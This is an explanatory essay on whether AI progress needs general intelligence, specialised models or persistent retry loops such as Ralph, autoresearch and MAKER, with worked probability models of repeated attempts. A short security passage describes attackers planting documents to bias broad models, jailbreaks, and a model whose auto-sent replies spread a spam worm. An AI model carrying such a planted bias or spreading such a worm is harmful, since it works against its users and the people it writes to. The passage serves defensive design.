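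Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals much more specifically, pursue many goals in many ways, and let more communities and disciplines help choose those goals. This could mean dividing computing power more evenly among different lines of research.

Supporters of AGI can answer that better definitions would solve most of these problems. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit Morris and colleagues with avoiding at least one of the traps. But they think many people want AGI as a goal because it promises one grand vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. They also doubt that any definition could rid the term of its hype. If the field must have an overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That is a worthy aim, but it is at least as vague as AGI, and people who agree on the wording will disagree just as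 much about what it means.

Their case consists of examples of bad practice in AI research, much of which has little to do with AGI. Benchmark chasing, for example, is common wherever there are benchmarks. They say only that AGI makes these problems worse, which is plausible, but they don't compare research that aims at AGI with research that does not.

Many AI researchers seem to share some of these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scholarly society, surveyed researchers for a 2025 report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. Of the 475 people who answered, 77% prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% prioritised pursuing AGI directly. The 77% were not thereby endorsing specialised systems, because a researcher can want AGI and also want its risks to be acceptable.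 About three quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yet 70% opposed halting AGI research until there are full safety and control mechanisms.

### A specialised success

Advocates of specialised AI most readily cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold uses the sequence of amino acids to predict where each atom will be. It relies partly on evidence from evolution, since two positions in the chain that tend to change together in related species probably touch in the folded protein.

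Every two years, entrants in a contest called CASP predict protein shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold reached a median score of about 92 out of 100, roughly as accurate as laboratory methods. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind was in a sense chasing a benchmark, but a high score required accurate predictions of the protein shapes that biologists wanted to know.

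Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* but still expect a system that works on proteins to gain from concentrating on them, even if its builders need to know less and less about proteins. This seems right, and learning to fold laundry as well would presumably do little to help the system with proteins.

Protein folding was unusually well suited to a specialised system, however. The question never changes, laboratories can check the answers, and biologists had already worked out well over 100,000 protein shapes that a program could learn from. Few problems in business or science have all three advantages. It also took people with a broad understanding of biology and computing to see that the problem was ready to be solved. And DeepMind built AlphaFold while pursuing AGI, so a developer evidently doesn't have to choose between specialised systems and AGI.

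### Security, cost and exact instructions

El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a more practical case. They call a system general if its users can ask it to do many different tasks, however complicated it is inside. By this standard, a firm with accountants, drivers and lawyers is specialised if it sells only bread. They argue that the usual objections to specialisation don't apply to algorithms, because algorithms, unlike people, don't get bored and ill if they do the same small task all day.

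Their main worry is security. Developers train broad models on huge collections of text from the web, some of it from dubious sources. An attacker's planted document may look odd among heart-clinic reports, but it is much harder to spot in a collection that covers every subject, so attackers have more room to bias the model unnoticed. Very large models make planted documents even harder to detect, because honest data are also widely scattered when there are so many numbers to adjust. The more text a model accepts as input, the more room there is for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around its safeguards.

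Specialised parts also allow engineers to apply the principle of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access its job requires. A program that reads X-rays needs the image and a processor, but no internet connection and no access to the hospital's email. If an attacker takes it over, the damage stays small as long as something else checks its output. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that without such a check, even a limited part can be dangerous. For example, a language model whose replies are sent automatically as emails can spread a spam worm.

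The argument about data doesn't quite fit the definition of a specialised system. A company can take a very broad language model and let customers use it only to translate. This meets the definition, but the model was trained on the same web text and has the same weaknesses. So a system with a narrow purpose is more secure only if its training is also narrow or access to it is limited.

Their economic argument is the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed for trade between countries. Suppose a large model can review 10 contracts or translate 20 letters in an hour, while a small one can review 1 contract or translate 10 letters. The large model is better at both, but in the time it takes to review a contract it could translate only 2 letters, while the small model could translate 10. A company with both should therefore give the small one letters to translate. This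 works only if the large model's time is scarce. If the company can cheaply run another copy, it may not need the small model at all.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues attach even more importance to specification, which means stating precisely what a system must do and what it cannot do safely. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification before running it. They can't do this for much of what people want from AI, because nobody has written an exact description of a good translation, and people disagree about which posts a social network should remove. For such tasks, El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest specifying who decides and how, much as a constitution sets out how to change the law without fixing all its wording in advance. In a project called WeBuildAI, for example, donors, recipients and volunteers helped decide how an algorithm distributed donated food. El-Mhamdi and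 colleagues also warn against too much specialisation, because a tool that fits one setting too closely may fail in any other.

### Many specialists and who directs them

A single specialised model cannot help much with a problem that spans several fields. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, propose "societies" of small models, each expert in one domain. They are concerned about the electricity and water that giant models consume, most of which now goes to running the models rather than training them. In their scheme, only the specialists needed for a question have to run, some perhaps on a phone, and developers can replace one without retraining the rest.

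They want to train each specialist on a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "drug A treats disease B" and "disease B damages organ C". A program follows a path through several facts, turns it into a question and uses the path to check the model's reasoning. In one medical project, researchers produced more than 24,000 exercises this way and used them to train a model with 32 billion adjustable numbers. Belova and colleagues report that it clearly outperformed larger general models on a test of 3,675 medical questions. In another project, a model with 14 billion adjustable numbers, trained on paths of up to three steps, also handled paths of four and five, and beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions. These results are impressive for models of this size, but questions that consist of linking known facts favour a model trained to do exactly that, and they cover only part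 of a doctor's work. The 32-billion model was also a ready-made language model before its medical training, so the project is better evidence for specialising late than for starting narrow.

The engineer Eric Drexler had described a more ambitious arrangement, called Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing range of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources and then delivering the result. One might translate documents and another design bridges. Some services would develop new ones, so the whole collection could keep improving and eventually do practically everything, without any single agent that pursues its own long-term plans. Drexler's subtitle presents these services as a form of general intelligence, and his proposal keeps broad ability but organises it differently.

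Both proposals depend on how the parts work together. Belova and colleagues assign this coordination to an orchestrator, a small model that interprets the user's request, divides it up, passes the pieces to specialist systems and combines their answers. For a patient with diabetic kidney disease, it might use specialists in diabetes, kidney disease, heart disease and drugs. It must also call them in the right order, since the drug specialist needs information about kidney function to assess whether a medicine is safe. If the request is ambiguous, the orchestrator has to prompt the user to clarify it. Belova and colleagues call this model "general-purpose" at one point, although they don't expect it to hold the specialists' knowledge.

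Whether that reintroduces general intelligence depends on how familiar the problems are. A good hospital receptionist can direct most patients to the right department without a medical degree. But if no department covers a patient's disease, someone has to notice the gap and work out what a new specialist would need to know. An orchestrator that could do this in any field would be very close to what supporters of AGI want to build. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open who, or what algorithm, should decide what each part specialises in. If people decide, they keep more control, but the system can expand into new fields only as fast as they can understand what is missing.

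## The case that persistence is enough for much of the work

Supporters of persistence think many goals require neither a broader model nor a team of specialists. Current models already succeed at many tasks some of the time. If a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, it can keep running the model until one does, and how well the model reasoned on that attempt hardly matters.

Johannes Kepler discovered the laws of planetary motion through persistent trial and error. In his 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares Kepler to a language model set to give unusual answers. Kepler spent some twenty years trying out theories, including ones about nested geometric solids and musical notes. Most were wrong, but he could test them against the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations, and three of the regularities he found became laws. Newton explained them only decades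 later.

Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, agrees that trying all kinds of things was important, but gives Brahe's data equal credit. He also thinks Kepler was lucky with his third law, which rested on just six planets. Johann Bode later fitted a different pattern to the planets' distances from the Sun. Uranus and Ceres also turned out to fit it, but Neptune was far off.

### Cleverness and intelligence

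Tao had already named this kind of problem-solving "artificial general cleverness" in a December 2025 Mastodon post. He meant the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. He doubted that current tools could produce genuine AGI, but thought this weaker ability was becoming real. A clever system may guess, try everything or reuse a trick from its training data, and people may be unable to tell how it found the answer. It can still be very useful if strict checks remove the bad attempts. Tao compares it to a magic trick, which is less impressive once you know how it works. He thinks cleverness and intelligence are much less connected in AI tools than in people, where they tend to go together.

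Morris and colleagues could count such cleverness as AGI if it covered enough tasks, but Tao cares about how a problem is solved. In the interview he describes two mathematicians who start with a promising idea, find that it fails, modify it and gradually learn what works and what doesn't. He compares AI tools to robots that can jump higher than any person but can't grab a handhold halfway up a cliff and jump again from there. The tools also forget what they did when a new session starts, so solving one problem leaves them no better at the next.

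Tao illustrates this with the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. AI had helped to solve about fifty of them, but systematic tests gave a success rate of only 1% or 2% on any given problem. At 1%, a company that tries 1,000 problems can expect to solve about ten, and it will look impressive if it doesn't report the failures. The attempts are still well worth making for someone who wants any ten problems solved, but they are much less useful to someone who needs the answer to a particular one.

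These remarks are now partly out of date. By July 2026, AI systems had found counterexamples to more conjectures, including the famous Jacobian conjecture. In *Brute intelligence* (2026), the technology writer Benn Stancil was struck by how little one of the people involved, the mathematician and startup founder Dmitry Rybin, had to contribute. Rybin told ChatGPT to make a breakthrough, then sent three more messages that essentially told it to keep going until it had a complete counterexample, which it found.

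Stancil calls this "brute intelligence". It is more like a million scientists testing educated guesses than a million monkeys typing every combination of letters. He suggests that if a system is fast enough, it makes little difference whether it is smarter than today's mathematicians. But the guesses have to be educated. If Rybin had sent the same messages to a chatbot from 2023, he would presumably have got nothing of value. His success shows how little a person may need to add to a strong model, but it doesn't show that a weak model would be enough.

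Stancil also proposes that if AI does best where it can calculate, test and try again, people should turn more of their problems into ones "shaped like math". For example, a head teacher who asks for a good timetable gives a program little to check. But if she specifies that no teacher may be in two rooms at once and no pupil may have more than two free periods a day, even a simple program can go through millions of timetables and keep the best.

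This may be the most useful idea in the case for persistence, because people can apply it without waiting for better models. But whoever writes the rules has to do some of the reasoning. If the head teacher forgets that the gym is closed on Fridays, the program will schedule sports there that day. Stancil accepts that some work can't be reshaped like this, including discoveries that depend on observing the world and decisions that depend on talking to people.

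### The Ralph loop

Programmers have taken persistence furthest, because they can test much of their work automatically. In July 2025 the developer Geoffrey Huntley published a technique he called Ralph, after the dim but cheerful Ralph Wiggum in *The Simpsons*. His post, *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, explains that the purest form of the technique is a single line of code that gives a coding agent a file of instructions, waits for it to finish and then starts it again with the same file.

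Before he starts the loop, Huntley discusses the project with a model at length and has it write detailed specifications. He also has an agent compare these with the existing code and make a to-do list. Each round then works like this:

1. The agent starts with a fresh context, which means that it sees nothing of the earlier rounds except what is in the files. It reads the instructions, the specifications and the to-do list.
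2. It picks the most important item on the list and searches the code in case an earlier round has already dealt with it.
3. It writes the code and runs the tests for that part.
4. When the tests pass, it updates the list, records anything useful it has found out about running the project, and saves the new version.
5. It stops, and the loop starts the next round.

Starting fresh helps because a model can only work from a limited amount of text at once. Huntley puts the limit at about 170,000 tokens, or word fragments, and finds that results get worse as the amount of text grows. His method therefore keeps each task small and stores the progress outside the model.

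This partly answers Tao's complaint about forgetting. The model learns nothing, but the next round starts with better code and notes, which serve as the handholds in Tao's picture. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) gives the example of a note for future rounds that one way of requesting user data is out of date, along with the name of its replacement. The agent can then read the note instead of repeating the mistake.

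Huntley used Ralph to build a new programming language called CURSED. The agents also wrote programs in it, although no model could have seen the language in training. But Huntley describes doing a lot of work himself. He watched the output, added an instruction whenever the agents kept making a mistake, and repeatedly threw away the to-do list. He noticed only after a month that his specification defined the same keyword in two conflicting ways. More rounds would not reliably fix this, because the agents were trying to follow the specification. He says the technique needs an experienced engineer, that it gets a new project about 90% finished, and that he would never use it on existing code.

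Ralph nevertheless spread quickly. According to Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, Anthropic released an official Ralph plugin for its coding tool, Claude Code, in December 2025, and videos about the technique were soon everywhere. The plugin continues the same session when the model tries to stop. Dex thinks this misses the point, which is to divide the work into small pieces with separate contexts. *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It* reports that the plugin tells the model to continue until it can truthfully declare the task complete. Unless the user adds tests, the model alone checks whether the work is complete.

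By January 2026, Osmani was describing similar loops for Claude Code and its rival Amp, and an experiment in which Cursor had hundreds of agents work on a web browser. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in a week. In June, the programmer Armin Ronacher, in *The Coming Loop* (2026), quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that he no longer prompts Claude himself and that his job "is to write loops."

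The stories of cheap, finished projects are harder to assess. Huntley claims that Ralph could replace most outsourcing of new projects at most companies, and mentions an engineer who made an extraordinary return on a contract. Dex says a loop produced six code repositories overnight at a hackathon. These are anecdotes from enthusiasts, and a browser with a million lines of code is not necessarily a good one. Dex's results were mixed. When he had Ralph build a productivity tool without reading the specifications, the result was bad because the specifications were wrong. His team liked a six-hour clean-up of some messy code but never merged it. Wojcik, who published his own version of the loop, writes in *I mostly stopped using Ralph* (2026) that he now seldom finds it useful.

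Ronacher has used a loop to translate a program into another programming language, and he thinks loops are also excellent for making code faster and looking for security holes. His experience suggests they work less well for code that people will have to maintain for years, because models tend to respond to each failure by adding another local safeguard when a better design would make the failure impossible. After many rounds, the program looks more robust but is harder to understand. The tests may not catch this, so more persistence makes it worse.

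### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, a loop that does a small piece of AI research. As Kahn (2026) describes in *The Karpathy Loop*, it gives an agent 630 lines of code for training a small language model. The agent reads the code, thinks of an improvement and edits the file. It then trains the model for exactly five minutes and measures the result. If the result is better, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it restores the previous version and tries something else.

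The measure is validation loss in bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the trained model would need to encode each byte of text it has not seen before. Lower is better, because a model that predicts the text better needs fewer bits. The five-minute training limit keeps the comparison fair. A larger network may be able to learn more, but it also takes longer to train, so it counts as an improvement only if it reaches a lower loss within the same five minutes.

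VentureBeat reports that one overnight run of 126 experiments cut the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697, about 2.8%. Most of the reduction came from many small improvements. In *Auto-research*, the newsletter writer adlrocha describes a session log with nearly the same gain. The most valuable change in that session was halving the batch size, the amount of text the network processes before each adjustment of its numbers. This presumably allowed more adjustments in five minutes, so it is unclear whether such gains would hold in a larger model trained for longer.

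Karpathy next let the agent run for about two days on a 12-layer model. It tried around 700 changes, of which about 20 helped. He then applied the successful changes to a 24-layer model. According to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, the time needed to train this model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The larger model was still tiny compared with commercial ones, so it is uncertain how far such gains carry over to those.

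Persistence works unusually well in autoresearch because an attempt takes five minutes, a failure does little harm, and the score shows even slight progress. The agent can keep one improvement and then look for the next, as with the lock whose dials click at the correct digit. Mathematicians usually have no such score for a partial proof.

Karpathy thinks agents can work this way on any measure that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported that 37 experiments overnight had improved one of his company's models by 19%, but outsiders can't check this because he used internal data. They can look at his work on Liquid, Shopify's public software for filling in web page templates. Willison (2026) recounts that Lütke used a variant of autoresearch on Liquid and submitted changes that, by Lütke's figures, made it 53% faster at its main job. The agent had a test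 suite to check whether the software still worked and a benchmark to measure its speed.

### Whether autoresearch is new

Critics said Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, methods developers have used for years to automate the design of AI models. Much of AutoML is tuning hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the batch size. Kahn quotes Karpathy's reply that the older methods for designing networks were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. But on Hacker News, Karpathy acknowledged that without more specific instructions the agent currently tends to do something like hyperparameter tuning.

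Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*. They took 14 settings from Karpathy's code and used classical methods to search for good values. One of these, TPE, divides past trials into good and bad ones and proposes values more typical of the good ones. Another, CMA-ES, samples around its current best guess and shifts that guess towards values that work well. Neither uses any knowledge of language models. Agents, by contrast, could rewrite the code freely. Ferreira and colleagues ran each method three times, with 24 hours of training time per run, and also tried a hybrid in which a language model could override CMA-ES on 30% of the trials. The table shows the average best loss for a selection of the methods. The starting code scored about 0.991.

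| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Agent editing the code, Qwen with 0.8 billion adjustable numbers | 0.9910 |
| Random choice of the 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing the code, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 |
| Agent editing the code, Qwen with 27 billion adjustable numbers | 0.9814 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 |
| Agent editing the code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 |
| TPE | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid with the smaller Qwen | 0.9766 |
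| Hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that agents don't beat the best classical methods. But TPE and the agent with Opus 4.6 differ by only 0.0002, and results varied by about ten times as much from run to run. With three runs each, this is effectively a tie. The agents also had no tools or internet access, unlike the one Karpathy described.

The critics seem to be right that much of autoresearch's gain was available without a language model. This counts against crediting the agent's reasoning, but not against persistence. TPE is nearly pure persistence, with good records and no understanding of the subject, and it matched one of the strongest models of early 2026. Its success depended on people who had already reduced the problem to 14 settings and chosen a sensible range for each, and it can't find anything outside those settings. Karpathy's agent, by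 contrast, found that a multiplier was missing from the code, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*.

The experiment also shows how poorly some language models learn from failure. Many combinations of settings made the training program run out of memory and crash. One method, in which the larger Qwen model chose the 14 settings, crashed on 48% of its trials even though the model had access to the earlier crashes, compared with 56% for random choice and 11% for TPE. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, a follow-up from August 2026, attributes the problem to such agents working from written summaries of past trials without a reliable statistical estimate of what will work next, and proposes giving them one. The hybrid's results suggest that this is sensible, since even the smaller Qwen did well when CMA-ES kept track of the trials.

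### How good the model has to be

Loops like Ralph probably became popular only in late 2025 because models had finally become good enough for repetition to be useful. Ralph is one line of code, so the difficulty of programming such loops can't explain the delay. The timing alone doesn't prove that better models were the cause, though, because Anthropic's plugin and the flood of videos appeared at about the same time.

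Ferreira and colleagues provide better evidence of a threshold. With the smaller Qwen model, the code-editing agent made an average of 369 attempts per run, but its final result was almost the same as its starting point. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, failed to produce working code in 87% to 94% of its attempts. Yet the same Qwen model was good enough for the hybrid, where it only had to suggest values for 14 settings. The ability a model needs for persistence to work therefore depends on how much of the problem other people or programs have already solved.

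Even a fairly capable model can persist without making progress. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) describes a randomised comparison at the data company Funnel between GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and Claude Opus 4.8, both working as agents that answer questions about company data. GLM-5.2 took 7.8 seconds per model call on average, compared with 18.1 for Opus. But it used tools 19 times per task, compared with 11 for Opus, and took 14% longer overall.

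In two runs, GLM-5.2 repeated a database query 113 and 254 times, although the query worked every time. In one of them, the model was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only the first 20 rows. An agent loop that checks for error messages would not have detected the problem.

Catovic blames the software around the model as much as the model. Some saved instructions referred to database tables that didn't exist, and nothing stopped the agent from repeating itself. Opus got around most of these problems anyway. Catovic recommends that engineers detect repeated calls and limit how long an agent may run. Such a limit would have stopped GLM-5.2 much sooner, but to find the missing rows, the model or an engineer had to realise that the tool showed only twenty. This is one company's experience, and Catovic doesn't report how often either model's answers were correct.

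## How repeated attempts make up for weak reasoning

An agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will eventually succeed if somebody keeps running it, but repeating the same useless query 254 times gets it nowhere. If the checker that decides whether an attempt worked is never wrong, the expected number of attempts can be calculated from the success rate. Real checkers are sometimes wrong, so these figures are a best case.

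### One task, many attempts

Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so that it fails with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, and *k* attempts all fail with a chance of (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. In every other case at least one of them succeeds, so the chance of success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each independent attempt has a probability *p* = 1% of success, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 299 give a 95% chance. When *p* is small, an even chance takes about 0.7/*p* attempts and a 95% chance about 3/*p*. A model with a tenth of the success rate per attempt needs about ten times as many attempts, which may be affordable if the model is much cheaper.

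If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, or 100 when *p* is 1%. But 100 attempts have only a 63% chance of producing a success, and if they all fail, the next 100 have the same 63% chance.

On a bicycle lock with 10,000 codes, a thief who crosses off the codes he has tried needs about 5,000 tries on average, while one who picks at random and forgets his failures needs 10,000. Remembering failures only halves the work in this case, but it saves far more when a failure also gives information about untried candidates.

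### Checking along the way

Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent gets each step right half the time. If a checker looks only at finished work, the agent needs 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 complete runs on average, or 10,240 steps, to get all ten right. If the checker looks at each step and lets the agent repeat it before going on, each step takes two tries on average and the whole task takes 20, about a five-hundredth of the work.

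Better reasoning would also help. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time but finds out only at the end whether it succeeded, it completes all ten steps in 35% of its runs, so it needs about 2.9 runs, or 29 steps, on average. On this task, a much weaker agent that checks every step needs about 20. The clicking bicycle lock shows the same effect.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) makes a similar point with a parable about two watchmakers. In Citizendium's retelling, *Parable of the two watchmakers*, Tempus and Hora both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and phone calls keep interrupting them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit and makes the watch from ten larger units. Hora prospers, while Tempus loses his shop.

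If there is a 1% chance that a phone call interrupts the work as each part is added, Tempus handles about 2.3 million parts on average for every watch he finishes. Hora completes 111 units of ten pieces each per watch and handles fewer than 1,200 pieces on average.

Neither watchmaker makes mistakes or checks anything. Hora's advantage is that he can keep finished work, and an agent needs to be able to do the same, as in Huntley's Ralph loop. But keeping a step is only useful if it helps reach the goal. A mathematician may prove a correct lemma that doesn't help prove the theorem, and a proof checker will still accept it.

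The biologist Richard Dawkins, in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), called the accumulation of small improvements cumulative selection. His example was a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including the spaces. A program that types 28 letters and spaces at random has about one chance in 10<sup>40</sup> of producing it. Dawkins's program started from a random line, copied it many times with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the target and repeated the process with that copy. It reached the target within a few dozen rounds.

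This worked because the program contained the target and could count a line with one more correct letter as an improvement. Autoresearch can measure partial progress in a similar way, using validation loss. Password guessing provides no such measure, because a guess with seven of its eight characters right is rejected like any other wrong guess.

### The half-life of an agent

Agents often work on long tasks without a check after each step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of how they fail. He used data from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software and AI research, and measured how long people took to do them. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of this human time, as a radioactive atom does of decaying. The agent then has a half-life, which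 is the length of task it completes half the time, also called its 50% time horizon.

If the half-life is *h*, the agent completes a task of length *t* with a chance of 0.5<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>. Doubling the length squares the chance, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't be relied on to do two.

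Ord's model also relates the time horizons for different success rates. The 80% horizon is the task length *t* at which 0.5<sup>*t*/*h*</sup> = 0.8, which gives *t* = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32*h*. For an agent with a one-hour half-life, the 80% horizon is about 19 minutes and the 99% horizon is 52 seconds.

The same agent succeeds at an eight-hour task once in 256 attempts. If someone can divide the task into eight one-hour parts and check each one, the agent needs about sixteen one-hour attempts instead of 256 eight-hour ones.

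The constant-failure-rate model roughly fitted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's tests at the time. Claude's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, close to the 19 minutes the model predicts from its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that AI models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, whereas a constant failure rate would make them only about three times shorter. Ord also noticed that people do better on very long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, where the model predicts about 6%.

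In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate. A new analysis had fitted the data with a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of success as 0.5<sup>(*t*/*h*)<sup>*κ*</sup></sup>. If *κ* is 1, the failure rate is constant. If *κ* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early part is less likely to fail later. The estimates of *κ* for AI models were all below 1 and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for humans was about 0.37.

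This makes a large difference to the case for persistence. With *κ* = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of one hour, the 80% horizon falls from 19 minutes to nine, but the chance of completing an eight-hour task rises from 0.4% to 9%. Success might then take eleven attempts on average, instead of 256. However, the curve is much less certain far from the 50% horizon. Ord points out that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, yet gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long.

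Whether eleven attempts would be enough also depends on why the average is 9%. The agent might have a 9% chance of solving each eight-hour task, or it might always solve 9% of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case repeated attempts would not help. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length cannot show which is true. If the failure rate is constant within each task but differs between tasks, the combined curve looks as if the rate fell during each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

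Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative. If an agent has a 9% chance of solving each task, two independent runs will both succeed on fewer than 1% of tasks, but if it always solves the same 9% of tasks, both runs will succeed on 9%. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which a model's runs on a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. So tasks that take people equally long can be much harder or easier for an agent, and an agent that has failed once will often fail again.

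Zhao also finds no evidence that the failure rate falls within a task. For five of the strongest models in METR's older data set, the rate may rise, but this depends on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. In the newer data set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

Another experiment came closer to Ord's original idea. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 runs on tasks of different lengths. A constant chance of failure per step fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models were nearly perfect up to a certain length, then suddenly began to fail. A half-life is therefore a reasonable first guess for some tasks, but a poor basis for promising 99% reliability on any of them.

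### A million moves without a mistake

One way to keep errors from accumulating over a long task is to catch each one before the next step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this to Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2<sup>20</sup> − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

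In earlier experiments, leading models that reason at length had solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't do such lengthy reasoning. Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. Each call to the model covers one move. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns the next move and the new position.
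2. The system discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these often come from confused reasoning.
3. It collects answers until one is three votes ahead of every other, then makes that move and passes the new position to the next call.

If the right answer has only one wrong competitor, a required lead of *k* votes selects the right one with a chance of

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

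Suppose the model gets one move in 1,000 wrong. Without voting, it has practically no chance of making every move correctly. Requiring the winning move to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. In the actual experiment, MAKER solved the whole puzzle without a mistake. The lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer would need only a few more votes per move.

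Voting requires a more accurate model than checking does, however. A perfect checker can find one correct answer among ninety-nine wrong ones, but that answer loses a vote if even a few of the wrong ones agree. MAKER needed a model that was already right on almost every move, so it shows that repetition can make good reasoning extremely reliable, but not that it can replace reasoning.

Even on such uniform moves, the errors were not fully independent. In two preliminary runs on 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong in both. But in the full run, one move took 18 rounds of voting because the model kept making the same kind of mistake. Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding confused answers helped mainly with such repeated errors, and they suggest rewording the prompt when an error persists.

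Few tasks divide into steps as cleanly as this one. The prompt supplied the whole strategy: move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and on the turns between, make the only legal move with another disk. Each call needs only the previous move and the current position of the disks. Correct answers are also identical, so a program can count the votes. In debugging, however, two good patches may not share a single line, and a programmer often can't list the steps of a repair before finding the fault.

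Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether a model can carry out a plan reliably, not whether it can think of one, and they leave open how many important problems people can divide in this way. In a first attempt to go further, they had agents divide multiplication problems themselves and vote on the results. With enough votes, the agents solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. But people have known how to divide up multiplication for centuries, so this is still far from planning research.

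### Why coverage rises slowly

A company with a hundred bugs can't use the average chance of success to predict how many of them repeated attempts will fix. If an agent has a 20% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the other half, it succeeds in 10% of its first attempts. Its coverage after *k* attempts is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>), which never passes 50%.

The table compares these tasks with two other invented sets on which the average chance is also 10%. In one, every task has the same chance. In the other, the chances vary widely and many are close to zero, though none is exactly zero. (They follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.3 and 2.7.)

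| Attempts per task | Coverage if every task has a 10% chance | Coverage if half have 20% and half have 0 | Coverage if chances vary widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 39% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | just under 50% | 68% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | just under 50% | 84% |

In the last column, ten times as many attempts roughly halve the share of unsolved tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why real coverage often rises this slowly. Other researchers had found that coverage on mathematics problems follows a power law,

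−log(coverage) ≈ *ak*<sup>−*b*</sup>

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the problems. When coverage is high, the left side is close to the share of problems still unsolved. With *b* = 0.3, as in the last column, multiplying the attempts by ten halves it.

On a single task, the chance of continued failure shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. Schaeffer and colleagues found this exponential decline on each of 128 mathematics problems, using results from the Pythia family of language models, but the average failure rate across the problems followed a power law. The models solve the easier problems early, so after many attempts the unsolved ones are mostly those on which a single attempt has a tiny chance of success.

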